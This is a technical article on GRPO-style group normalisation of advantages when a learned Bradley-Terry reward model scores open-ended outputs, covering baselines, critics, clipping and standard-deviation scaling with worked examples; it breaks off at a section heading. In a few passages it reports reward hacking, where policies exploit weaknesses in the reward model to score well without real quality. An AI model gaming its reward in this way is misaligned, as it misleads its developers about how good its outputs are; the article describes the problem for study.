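# Group-relative advantage normalisation with learned reward models on open-ended tasks

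## Reward-model scores and how they train a language model

Group-relative advantage normalisation is a step in training language models by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the outputs that earned more. For each prompt, the algorithm samples several responses and scores them. It subtracts the group's average score from each score and usually divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The resulting advantage determines whether training makes a response more or less likely, and by how much. The best-known algorithm of this kind is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024.

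Much of the work with GRPO concerns mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Programs can't do this for open-ended tasks such as dialogue, summarisation or creative writing, so the scores have to come from another neural network. The effect of the normalisation then depends on what those scores mean.

### Learning a score from preferences

Most people can read two condolence letters and pick the better one, even though nobody can write down a rule that separates good letters from bad. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on that ability. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. The reward model is usually a language model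 too, with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of a response into a single number.

The training data consist of a prompt $x$, a response $y_c$ that an annotator chose and a response $y_r$ that the annotator rejected. No annotator ever supplies a score. To get from choices to scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams from match results. It gives each competitor a positive strength $p$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$, where the score $r$ can be any real number, turns this into

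$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$, the sigmoid, maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts the network to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

over the whole set of pairs. If the network scores the chosen response 1.0 above the rejected one, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If it has them the wrong way round by the same amount, the loss is 1.31.

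Only the difference between two scores enters the loss, and this has a consequence for everything that follows. Take any function $C(x)$ that depends on the prompt but not on the response, and add it to every score:

$$\big(r(x,y_c)+C(x)\big)-\big(r(x,y_r)+C(x)\big)=r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r).$$

Adding the same constant to the scores of both responses does not change the loss. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) note in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that the preference data therefore do not uniquely determine the reward model. A network that scores two responses at 7 and 6 fits the data exactly as well as one that scores them at 0.5 and −0.5. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, so a limerick that scores 3 is not necessarily better than legal advice that scores 1. A trained network does output a definite level for each prompt, because it uses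 the same weights everywhere, but the preferences did not fix that level.

Further assumptions or data could determine the level of the scores. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that annotators can also compare responses to different prompts, and that doing so may train better reward models. $C(x)$ does not cancel in these comparisons, so the annotators' choices would carry information about it. Annotators usually compare responses to the same prompt, however, which leaves the level arbitrary.

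A difference between two scores for the same prompt does have a meaning, since the sigmoid converts it into a predicted preference rate.

| Score gap | Predicted preference for the higher-scoring response |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 1.0 | 73% |
| 3.0 | 95% |

So a gap of 0.1 is very nearly a coin toss, while a gap of 1.0 is a clear, though far from unanimous, preference.

These percentages are only as reliable as the model's assumptions. Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions that yields the model. They assume that every response has a fixed true value, and that each annotator perceives that value with a personal bias and picks whichever response looks better. They also assume that the difference between an annotator's biases on the two responses follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution. Using a normal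 distribution instead would change the conversion from gaps to percentages.

The gap also measures agreement among readers rather than the size of an improvement. Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce graded ratings to "chosen" or "rejected". Meta added a margin to the loss for Llama 2 to keep some information about how strong a preference was, then removed it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. Without a margin, a small improvement that every reader notices can produce a larger gap than a big improvement that readers disagree about.

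Little data supports any single score. In the Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models by human votes, Sun and colleagues count more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, by contrast, each response appears in exactly one comparison. The network therefore has to predict scores from features of the text, both for the responses it trained on and for new ones that a language model writes later, so the gap between two scores is an estimate with its own error.

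### From scores to updates

The language model in training is called the policy, because reinforcement learning treats it as a rule for choosing actions, here a probability distribution over responses. Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, answers prompt $x$ with response $y$. Training aims to raise the expected score. One cannot differentiate through the act of sampling a text, but the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ gives a way round:

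$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

This is the policy gradient. The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make response $y$ more probable. The reward scales the step and, when negative, reverses it. In practice the algorithm samples a batch of responses, multiplies each direction by the corresponding reward and averages the results. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (the words or word fragments the model generates), so the reward multiplies the gradient for every token in the response.

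The arbitrary constant becomes a nuisance at this point. With scores of 7 and 6, both responses get a strong push upwards. With 0.5 and −0.5, one goes up and the other down, although the two pairs of scores express the same preference. Over infinitely many samples the difference would vanish, because for any number $b(x)$ that does not depend on the response

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b(x)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b(x)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

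Real batches are small, so a large offset common to all rewards adds a lot of random variation to the update. To remove the offset, practitioners subtract a baseline $b(x)$, ideally close to the policy's expected score on that prompt. This reduces the variation and, by the same identity, leaves the average update unchanged. The reward minus the baseline is the advantage, which multiplies the gradient in place of the raw reward. A response that scores below the baseline has a negative advantage.

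A second addition keeps the policy near its starting point. The reward model is only a proxy for human judgement, and a policy that strays far from the texts on which the reward model trained can find responses that score well and read badly. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

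The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses and grows as those probabilities move apart. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises this divergence.

This objective has a known exact solution, which Wang and colleagues use in their derivation. The ideal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. For two responses to the same prompt it follows that

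$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}.$$

$C(x)$ cancels again, leaving only the gap. With $\beta=1$, a gap of 1.0 multiplies the odds of the better response by about 2.7, and a gap of 0.1 multiplies them by about 1.1. An objective built on raw scores thus changes the policy less when the predicted preference is close to even than when it is clear. Whether an algorithm preserves that proportion in practice depends on how it computes the advantage.

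### Two sources for the baseline

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the algorithm most closely associated with early RLHF. It trains a second network, the critic, to predict at each token how much reward is still to come, and uses these predictions as the baseline. The critic is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train well because the reward model usually scores only the finished response.

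*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, gives those two difficulties as the reason for doing without a critic. GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to one prompt, obtains their scores $r_1,\dots,r_G$ and sets the advantage of response $i$ to

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where std, the standard deviation, is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Every token of response $i$ receives the same $A_i$. The subtraction is group centring, the division is group scaling, and the two together are group normalisation.

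Like PPO, GRPO limits how far one batch of responses can move the policy. It compares each token's current probability with its probability when it was sampled, and stops pushing the probability further once the ratio has passed a set margin in the intended direction. PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from each token's reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term, so the penalty is not included in the group's scores.

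Group centring suits a Bradley–Terry reward model well. The constant $C(x)$ shifts each score and the group's mean by the same amount, so it cancels out of the advantage, whatever its value. *DeepSeekMath* makes a similar point in favour of the method, noting that reward models generally learn from comparisons between answers to the same question and that a group-relative advantage is itself such a comparison. This argument supports subtracting the group's mean but not dividing by its standard deviation, because the size of the gap between two scores has a meaning in the Bradley–Terry model, and the division changes that size.

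### Where GRPO came from, and where it is in use

The original GRPO paper does not support the belief that the method was designed for binary rewards. That belief is easy to form because GRPO is known for tasks whose answers can be marked right or wrong. For example, *ArrowGEV* (2026), a paper on locating events in video, introduces it as particularly suitable for tasks with well-defined answers, such as mathematical reasoning.

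*DeepSeekMath* scored responses with a learned reward model, which the team trained from their own 7-billion-parameter base model. They then ran GRPO on about 144,000 mathematics questions, with 64 responses to each and a KL coefficient of 0.04. The resulting language model correctly answered 88.2% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 51.7% of those in MATH, a set of competition problems.

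The paper presents graded scores as an advantage of GRPO, which can reward and penalise responses in proportion to their scores. It compares GRPO with online rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a simpler procedure that reinforces every correct response equally and ignores incorrect ones. In a test with a smaller model, GRPO did better on two benchmarks. However, GRPO adds both penalties and gradation, so the comparison cannot show which of them helped.

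The tasks were still mathematics, and the labels that trained the reward model came from a rule that checked the answers. The experiment therefore shows GRPO working with a learned score on tasks where answers can be checked, but it is not evidence about dialogue or fiction. The paper acknowledges that existing algorithms rely fully on the reward signal. It cites a carefully annotated dataset of reasoning steps in which about 20% of the labels were wrong, and lists robustness to noisy rewards as a goal for future work.

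GRPO's link with binary rewards comes more from DeepSeek's later work. According to Lambert, the company used GRPO for its general model DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from the January 2025 report on R1, says that the precursor R1-Zero used only rule-based rewards for accuracy and format. The developers avoided a neural reward model because they had found that large-scale training with one was prone to reward hacking, in which the score rises without a matching rise in true quality. A developer who wants a model to write better short stories cannot avoid the problem this way, because there is no rule for judging a story's quality.

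Researchers have combined group-based training with learned or judge-given scores. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) first uses GRPO to train a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its assessment, and then uses GRPO again to train a policy on that model's verdicts, with eight responses per prompt. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) includes a GRPO variant in which a fixed 14-billion-parameter language model reads each response alongside a reference answer and grades it from 1 to 10. The grade is then rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each group has only four responses, compared with 64 in the original GRPO work, so the mean and standard deviation are computed from very few scores. These grades do not come from a Bradley–Terry loss, so a gap of 0.1 between two of them does not correspond to a 52.5% preference, or to any other percentage, unless someone measures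 how the judge's grades relate to people's choices.

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), the policy writes stories of about 1,000 words, and a cheap grader stands in for an expert one during reinforcement learning. According to the instructions for writing the cheap grader's rubric, the two graders need only "agree on \*advantage\* rather than absolute reward". A cheap grader that scored every story two points too low would meet that standard if it kept the differences between stories right.

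## How subtracting a baseline turns a score into a penalty

Suppose a policy writes four condolence letters for the same prompt, and the reward model scores them 3.1, 2.9, 2.8 and 2.4. The mean is 2.8, so subtracting it gives advantages of +0.3, +0.1, 0 and −0.4. The first two letters' advantages push their probabilities up, the third letter contributes nothing to the policy gradient, and the fourth letter's advantage pushes its probability down even though its score is positive.

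Subtracting the baseline turns the fourth letter's upward push of 2.4 into a penalty of 0.4. But averaged over many samples, a below-average letter loses probability with or without the baseline.

### The average update with and without a baseline

Take a policy that chooses among only three responses, with one adjustable number, a logit $z_k$, for each. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

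$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Let the probabilities be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the scores 3.0, 2.8 and 2.0. When the algorithm draws response $y$, the gradient of $\log p_y$ with respect to $z_k$ is $1-p_k$ if $k=y$ and $-p_k$ otherwise. A positive reward therefore raises the logit of the drawn response and lowers the other two. Averaging over all possible draws gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial z_k}=p_k\,(r_k-\bar r),\qquad \bar r=\sum_j p_j r_j=2.74.$$

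The expected gradients are 0.13, 0.018 and −0.148. The policy's average score $\bar r$ appears in this formula even before we subtract a baseline. Subtracting some number $b$ from every reward lowers both $r_k$ and $\bar r$ by $b$, so the expected gradients stay the same. It does change the effect of each draw, as the pushes on the third response's logit show.

| Response drawn | Probability | Score | Push on third logit, no baseline | Push on third logit, baseline 2.74 |
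|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 3.0 | −0.60 | −0.05 |
| Second | 0.3 | 2.8 | −0.56 | −0.01 |
| Third | 0.2 | 2.0 | +1.60 | −0.59 |
| Average | | | −0.148 | −0.148 |

Without a baseline, sampling the worst response raises its probability. Its probability still falls on average, because the policy samples the other two responses four times as often and each of those samples lowers it. With the baseline, most of the decline comes from samples of the worst response itself.

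The cancellation requires a baseline that does not depend on the sampled response, and *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) warns that violating this condition can lead the policy to a worse result. In the extreme case where a network reads each finished response and predicts its score perfectly, subtracting that prediction would make every advantage zero, and the policy would learn nothing. *Le Critique* (2026) applies the condition to single tokens, where the baseline may use any extra information that is independent of the next token, given the text so far. So a baseline could use a reference answer that the policy never sees, but not the rest of the policy's own response.

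### Small samples and reused batches

In the three-response example, subtracting a baseline cuts the standard deviation of the push on the third logit from 0.87 to 0.22. Without the baseline, estimating the average push equally well would take about fifteen times as many samples. Batches of four draws would also raise the worst response's logit about 18% of the time, which never happens with the baseline because every possible draw lowers that logit.

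A second complication arises when developers reuse a batch, and Lambert notes that they commonly take one to four gradient steps on the same samples. After the first step, the samples come from a slightly outdated policy, so PPO and GRPO multiply each token's push by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when it was sampled. This ratio corrects the average update, and the baseline still cancels out of it. But both algorithms also limit the ratio, which is called clipping, and this discards some pushes depending on the sign of the advantage. Since the baseline determines that sign, it now affects the average update as well as the noise.

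If three sampled responses have raw scores of 3.0, 2.8 and 2.0, all their multipliers are positive, and the clip can only limit increases in their probabilities. Subtracting a baseline of 2.74 makes the third response's multiplier negative, and the clip then limits how far that response's probability falls.

### From score to advantage in PPO

PPO takes its baseline from a critic, and several steps lie between the reward model's output and the number that multiplies the gradient. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) document more than 20 choices about steps like these from their reproduction of OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts. They take a response's score only from the reward model's output at the special token that ends it. In one of their examples, the output there is 0.65, while the outputs at earlier tokens run as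 low as −7.04. Almost every earlier output was negative across all their policies and reward models. The score of a response cut off by the length limit would therefore be a poor measure of its quality.

PPO then subtracts each token's share of the KL penalty and brings in the critic. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) uses a critic that starts as a copy of the reward model, and computes the advantage of token $t$ as

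$$A_t=G_t-V(s_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the prompt plus the text so far, $V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction and $G_t$ is the reward the response actually collected from that token onwards.

Most current implementations use a more elaborate formula, generalised advantage estimation. It starts from the change in the critic's prediction at each step,

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

and adds up the present and later changes with shrinking weights:

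$$A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

$r_t$ is the reward for token $t$, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards (for language models it is often 1, meaning no discount). $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead the sum extends. An example response has three tokens, a final score of 2.4 and no KL penalty, with $\gamma=1$.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
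|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's prediction before the token | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Change $\delta_t$ | +0.1 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Advantage, $\lambda=1$ | −0.30 | −0.40 | −0.10 |
| Advantage, $\lambda=0.95$ | −0.28 | −0.40 | −0.10 |
| Advantage, $\lambda=0$ | +0.10 | −0.30 | −0.10 |

With $\lambda=1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, so each token's advantage is the final score minus the prediction at that token. With $\lambda=0$, only the immediate change counts, so the first token has a positive advantage even though the response scored below the initial prediction. GRPO would give all three tokens the same advantage.

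Many implementations then whiten the advantages. They subtract the mean of the advantages in a minibatch (the portion of the batch used for one gradient step) and divide by their standard deviation, as described in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023). The subtraction can change an advantage's sign. If four advantages from four different prompts are +0.5, +0.4, +0.3 and 0, their mean is 0.3, and the last becomes −0.3 because the responses to the other prompts exceeded their predictions by more. The division preserves the ratios between the mean-subtracted advantages because, unlike group scaling, it uses the same divisor for every prompt in the minibatch.

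Developers can also adjust the rewards before using the critic. According to *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023), some PPO implementations shift and rescale the reward to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while others only scale the step-level rewards in a batch to standard deviation 1, which preserves their signs. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* used neither method.

OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used a simpler adjustment, shifting all reward-model scores by one constant so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero. The shift doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss, and a well-trained critic would compensate for it. But it helps early in training, when a new critic may predict values near zero. If typical scores were around 5, nearly every early sample would seem much better than expected. A single constant can't correct for score levels that differ between prompts. If limericks score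 around 3 and legal advice around 1, subtracting 2 from every score makes training favor nearly every limerick and penalize nearly every piece of legal advice. A critic takes the prompt as input, so it can learn the two levels separately.

### When the critic is wrong

If the critic predicts 3.3 for the condolence prompt, all four letters have negative advantages, from −0.2 to −0.9. If it predicts 2.0, all four advantages are positive. Neither error changes the average update when $\lambda=1$ and nothing gets clipped, because the prediction does not depend on what the policy goes on to write. But the errors add noise, and they determine whether a batch mostly suppresses or mostly reinforces its responses.

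When $\lambda$ is below 1, a wrong critic can also change the average. The prediction $V(s_{t+1})$ depends on token $t$ because it is made after the policy has chosen that token. If the critic overrates texts that open with an apology, the apology gets a positive $\delta_t$ and training reinforces it, whatever the reward model's final score. Later terms in the sum correct part of this error, but less of it when $\lambda$ is smaller.

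A critic that begins as a copy of the reward model is likely to make large errors at the start of training, because it inherits the model's outputs at intermediate tokens. If those outputs resemble the ones Huang and colleagues found, the critic's first predictions might be around −5 for a response that ends up scoring 0.65, which would make the advantages large and positive. Whitening removes the part of this error that all tokens share.

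Errors can also build up later if the policy improves faster than the critic learns, because its predictions then lag behind and most advantages come out positive. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that advantages drift along with the critic's predictions and corrupt the policy's updates without any obvious sign.

### Baselines from other responses

The simplest replacement is the group mean. It comes from the current policy's own samples, so it can't lag behind the policy. It has a small technical flaw, which is that the mean includes each response's own score, so the baseline is not independent of the response.

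REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) avoids this by comparing each response with the mean of the others, $b_i$. The two methods turn out to be almost the same. The group's scores add up to $r_i+(G-1)b_i$, and dividing that sum by $G$ gives the group mean, so

$$r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)=\frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i-b_i).$$

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove this for right-or-wrong rewards in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, but the algebra holds for any scores. The best condolence letter scored 3.1 and the other three average 2.7, so its leave-one-out advantage is 0.4. Its centred advantage is 0.3, which is 0.75 times as large. That factor depends only on group size, and it rises from 0.75 for groups of four to 0.98 for groups of 64. As long as all groups are the same size, it acts like a slightly smaller learning rate (the setting that controls the size of every update).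 The group mean's flaw is therefore harmless, as *Le Critique* also points out.

ReMax, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023 as a simpler alternative to PPO for RLHF, uses a different baseline, the score of a greedily generated response. For each prompt, the policy generates this one extra response by choosing the most probable token at every step. Because the baseline does not depend on the sampled response, subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged.

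| Baseline | Score 3.1 | Score 2.9 | Score 2.8 | Score 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3.1 | +2.9 | +2.8 | +2.4 |
| Group mean (2.8) | +0.3 | +0.1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Mean of the other three | +0.40 | +0.13 | 0 | −0.53 |
| Greedy response scoring 3.0 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Critic predicting 3.3 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.9 |

The greedy baseline penalises three of the four letters here. Had the greedy response scored 2.3, it would have penalised none.

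Small groups make the baseline noisy, which is one of the objections to GRPO in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025). If scores for a prompt vary independently, the mean of four is off by about half their standard deviation, and the mean of 64 by about an eighth. A letter scoring 2.9 gets +0.1 in the group above, but −0.15 in a group where the other three score 3.2, 3.1 and 3.0. These errors average out over many groups, but any one update may make a better-than-average response less likely.

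A group mean also doesn't account for what happens in the middle of a response or conversation. *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared the two kinds of baseline on dialogues in which a model pursues a private goal without damaging a relationship. At every turn, a reward model wrote two to four pass-or-fail criteria for each of six qualities, and the reward combined the pass rates with a judgement of the outcome. According to the paper's analysis, GRPO applies the same baseline to every dialogue at a given turn, even though one conversation may be close to agreement and another close to collapse. This adds noise to the update, and the noise grows with dialogue length. Against a GPT-5.5 conversation partner, a 7-billion-parameter policy trained with PPO achieved its goal 9.9 percentage points more often than one trained with GRPO on the same rewards.

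The result favours critics for long conversations, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the baseline because its version of GRPO also included group scaling. The theoretical comparison also assumes that PPO's critic predicts the expected return exactly, which is hard to achieve. The case for critics is weaker for a single letter or summary, where one score arrives at the end.

### Every uneven group has a loser

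Centred advantages add up to zero, so unless all the scores in a group are equal, at least one response has a negative advantage, however good or bad the group is. Four excellent letters scoring 7.1, 6.9, 6.8 and 6.4 would get the same advantages as the original four, and so would four terrible ones scoring −5.9, −6.1, −6.2 and −6.6. The leave-one-out baseline has the same property, since it only rescales the advantages.

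This outcome makes sense for a Bradley–Terry reward model, because only the gaps between its scores have meaning. It also agrees with the training objective, whose optimal policy makes the worst of four superb letters less likely relative to the others, by an amount that depends on the KL coefficient $\beta$. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* used values such as 0.05, at which a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the better response by about 7, and a gap of 0.4 multiplies them by almost 3,000. A policy that reached this optimum would hardly ever write the fourth letter, even though the reward model predicts that it would be preferred to the third about 40% of the time.

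The mean is also sensitive to outliers. If three ordinary letters score 2.8 and a fourth scores 6.0, perhaps because it exploits a weakness in the reward model, the mean rises to 3.6. Each ordinary letter then gets −0.8 and the outlier gets +2.4. An error in one score therefore changes the training signal for every response in the group.

Developers can move the dividing line. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) analyses a family of methods that add an offset $\delta$ to the baseline:

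$$A_i=r_i-\big(\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)+\delta\big).$$

The paper analyses right-or-wrong rewards, where a positive $\delta$ weakens the push towards successes and strengthens the push away from failures. The same happens with graded scores, such as those for the condolence letters. There, $\delta=0.1$ gives advantages of +0.2, 0, −0.1 and −0.5, while $\delta=-0.4$ gives +0.7, +0.5, +0.4 and 0, so no letter has a negative advantage. The fourth letter would still tend to lose probability in the second case, by the argument about averages, because the others are pushed up more. An offset changes the average update only when clipping or outdated samples prevent its effects from cancelling out.

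### What clipping does to a negative advantage

Clipping works on only one side for a token with a negative advantage, as Lambert shows by going through the cases. With the common margin of 0.2, a token that had probability 0.10 when the policy sampled it gets a downward push until its probability falls below 0.08, where the gradient from this sample becomes zero. If other updates have meanwhile raised the probability to 0.15, the clip does not apply. The downward push is 1.5 times as strong as at the start, because it is multiplied by the ratio of the current probability to the original one, and clipping sets no upper limit on this ratio.

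Even with clipping, a token's probability can fall by more than the margin. The ratio is exactly 1 on the first gradient step, so clipping has no effect if a developer takes only one step per batch. Clipping also doesn't hold a token's probability in place, because pushes on other tokens change the same network parameters and can lower it further. The margin also starts again with each batch, so ten consecutive cuts of 20% would leave a token with about 11% of its original probability.

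The penalty falls on every token of the response, whether or not that token lowered the score. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports this for mathematics, where all the tokens of a wrong answer receive a negative gradient. In open-ended writing, a letter that is slightly worse than the others in its group will share many good phrases with them. Group centring protects some of these phrases. If all four letters open with the same sentence, the gradients for that sentence are identical and the advantages that weight them sum to zero, so the updates cancel (exactly, if the letters are equally long, because GRPO averages over each response's tokens). Once the letters diverge, the fourth letter's good sentences are penalised along with its bad ones, and only comparisons in other groups can make the good ones more likely again.

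### Where the lost probability goes

Probabilities must sum to one, so when a penalised token loses probability, other tokens gain it. With a softmax, a small gradient step on a token $y$ with a negative advantage $A$ raises the logit of every other token $v$ in proportion to $|A|\,p_v$. The most probable alternative therefore gets the largest increase.

In the three-response example, one full step on the third response, which has an advantage of −0.74, changes the probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.60, 0.31 and 0.09. Over nine tenths of the lost probability goes to the first response, although it was less than twice as likely as the second and was not sampled or scored in that step. Real steps are far smaller, but they go in the same direction.

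A penalty on an unlikely token can change other tokens' probabilities more than its own. Let three tokens have probabilities 0.90, 0.099 and 0.001, and penalise the last with an advantage of −1. A full step gives about 0.953, 0.047 and 0.0002. The penalised token loses only about 0.0008, but the second token loses about half its probability to the first. *SPS* (2026) describes this as the squeezing effect, in which negative updates to improbable tokens concentrate the distribution on the token that is already most likely.

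*Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version and adds the opposite case, in which penalising the most probable token flattens the distribution because the probability it loses goes to less likely tokens. In the example, an advantage of −0.74 on the first response changes the probabilities to about 0.36, 0.39 and 0.24. Whether penalties make a policy more or less varied therefore depends on which tokens they apply to.

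Peng and colleagues then tracked these probabilities while training two models on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Under GRPO, the models increasingly sampled their most probable tokens. Training on correct answers alone accelerated this trend, while training on wrong answers alone slowed it but did not stop it. The softmax argument does not depend on where the reward comes from, so it also applies to learned scores. The speed of the effect may differ, since a story usually has more acceptable next words than a calculation.

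### Learning only from winners or only from losers

*EAPO* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the two kinds of push separately on an open-ended task. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer patients' questions from two Chinese medical datasets, RJUA (urology) and CMD (many specialties). The reward combined a format check, word overlap with a reference answer (ROUGE-L), similarity in meaning to that answer as scored by a neural reranker, and a language model's grade for the reasoning. The policy generated four responses per question, and any response at or above the group mean counted as positive. One version trained only on the positive responses, another only on the negative ones, and ordinary GRPO used both.

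| Dataset | Trained on | Word overlap | Reranker | Judge's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RJUA | Both | 0.312 | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| RJUA | Positive only | 0.293 | 0.940 | 0.738 |
| RJUA | Negative only | 0.327 | 0.971 | 0.702 |
| CMD | Both | 0.186 | 0.783 | 0.649 |
| CMD | Positive only | 0.147 | 0.688 | 0.783 |
| CMD | Negative only | 0.194 | 0.792 | 0.544 |

A model can evidently learn a good deal from below-average responses alone. On both datasets, the model that learned only from these came closer to the reference answers than the model that learned only from above-average ones. The judge preferred the latter model, by a wide margin on CMD. Word overlap and reranker similarity were also part of the training reward, so high scores on them partly show that the policy had optimised its reward.

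During training on positive responses alone, entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads probability over possible next tokens, dropped quickly and the answers became shorter. With negative responses alone, entropy stayed higher and the answers grew longer. The higher entropy fits Peng and colleagues' finding that probability concentrated more slowly when they trained on wrong answers only.

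Zeng and colleagues then varied the weights and concluded that negative responses should count about five times as much as positive ones. On RJUA, both settings with that ratio raised word overlap to about 0.34, compared with 0.30 for equal weights. Some of this difference may be noise, since the paper gives two values for equal weights on RJUA, 0.312 and 0.301. On CMD the gain was very small, with word overlap of 0.186 and 0.187 against 0.184, and one of the two settings had a clearly lower reranker score than equal weights. Their own method adjusts the weight of positive responses as entropy changes, lowering it when the policy becomes too predictable. It averaged 0.664 on RJUA, compared with 0.662 for training on negative responses alone and 0.655 for GRPO. All of these runs used advantages that GRPO had already divided by the group's standard deviation, so a below-average answer could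 be penalised heavily even when its score was only slightly lower than the others.

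## What dividing by the group's standard deviation does

Centring gave the four condolence letters advantages of +0.3, +0.1, 0 and −0.4. The standard deviation of their scores is about 0.255, and dividing by it gives +1.18, +0.39, 0 and −1.57. The order and signs stay the same, and the first advantage is still three times the second, so within a single group the division changes only the size of the update.

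But the multiplier differs from prompt to prompt, so the division changes how much weight each prompt gets relative to the others. For now, we assume the scores are exact, so every gap between them reflects a real difference in how often people would prefer one response to another.

### Equal advantages from unequal gaps

Two prompts with three responses each show the effect.

| | Scores | Centred | Standard deviation | After division |
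|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0, 0.5, 1 | −0.5, 0, +0.5 | 0.408 | −1.22, 0, +1.22 |
| Prompt B | 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 | −0.05, 0, +0.05 | 0.041 | −1.22, 0, +1.22 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, 73% of people would prefer the best response to the worst for prompt A, and 52.5% would for prompt B. Dividing by each group's standard deviation gives the two prompts the same set of advantages.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, describe the normalisation as invariant to shift and scale. Replacing every score $r$ in a group with $ar+c$, where $a$ is positive, leaves the advantages unchanged. Subtracting the group's mean already removes $c$, which the preference data never determined. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes $a$, even though doubling every gap between scores would change the predicted preference rates, so the data did determine the scale.

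The squared advantages in a group always add up to $G$:

$$\sum_i A_i^2=\frac{\sum_i\big(r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)\big)^2}{\mathrm{std}(r)^2}=G.$$

Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the advantages a root-mean-square size of 1, however close together the scores are, unless they are all equal. In that case the formula becomes 0/0, which Vojnovic and Yun set to zero, so the group contributes nothing.

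### Why the optimiser does not undo it

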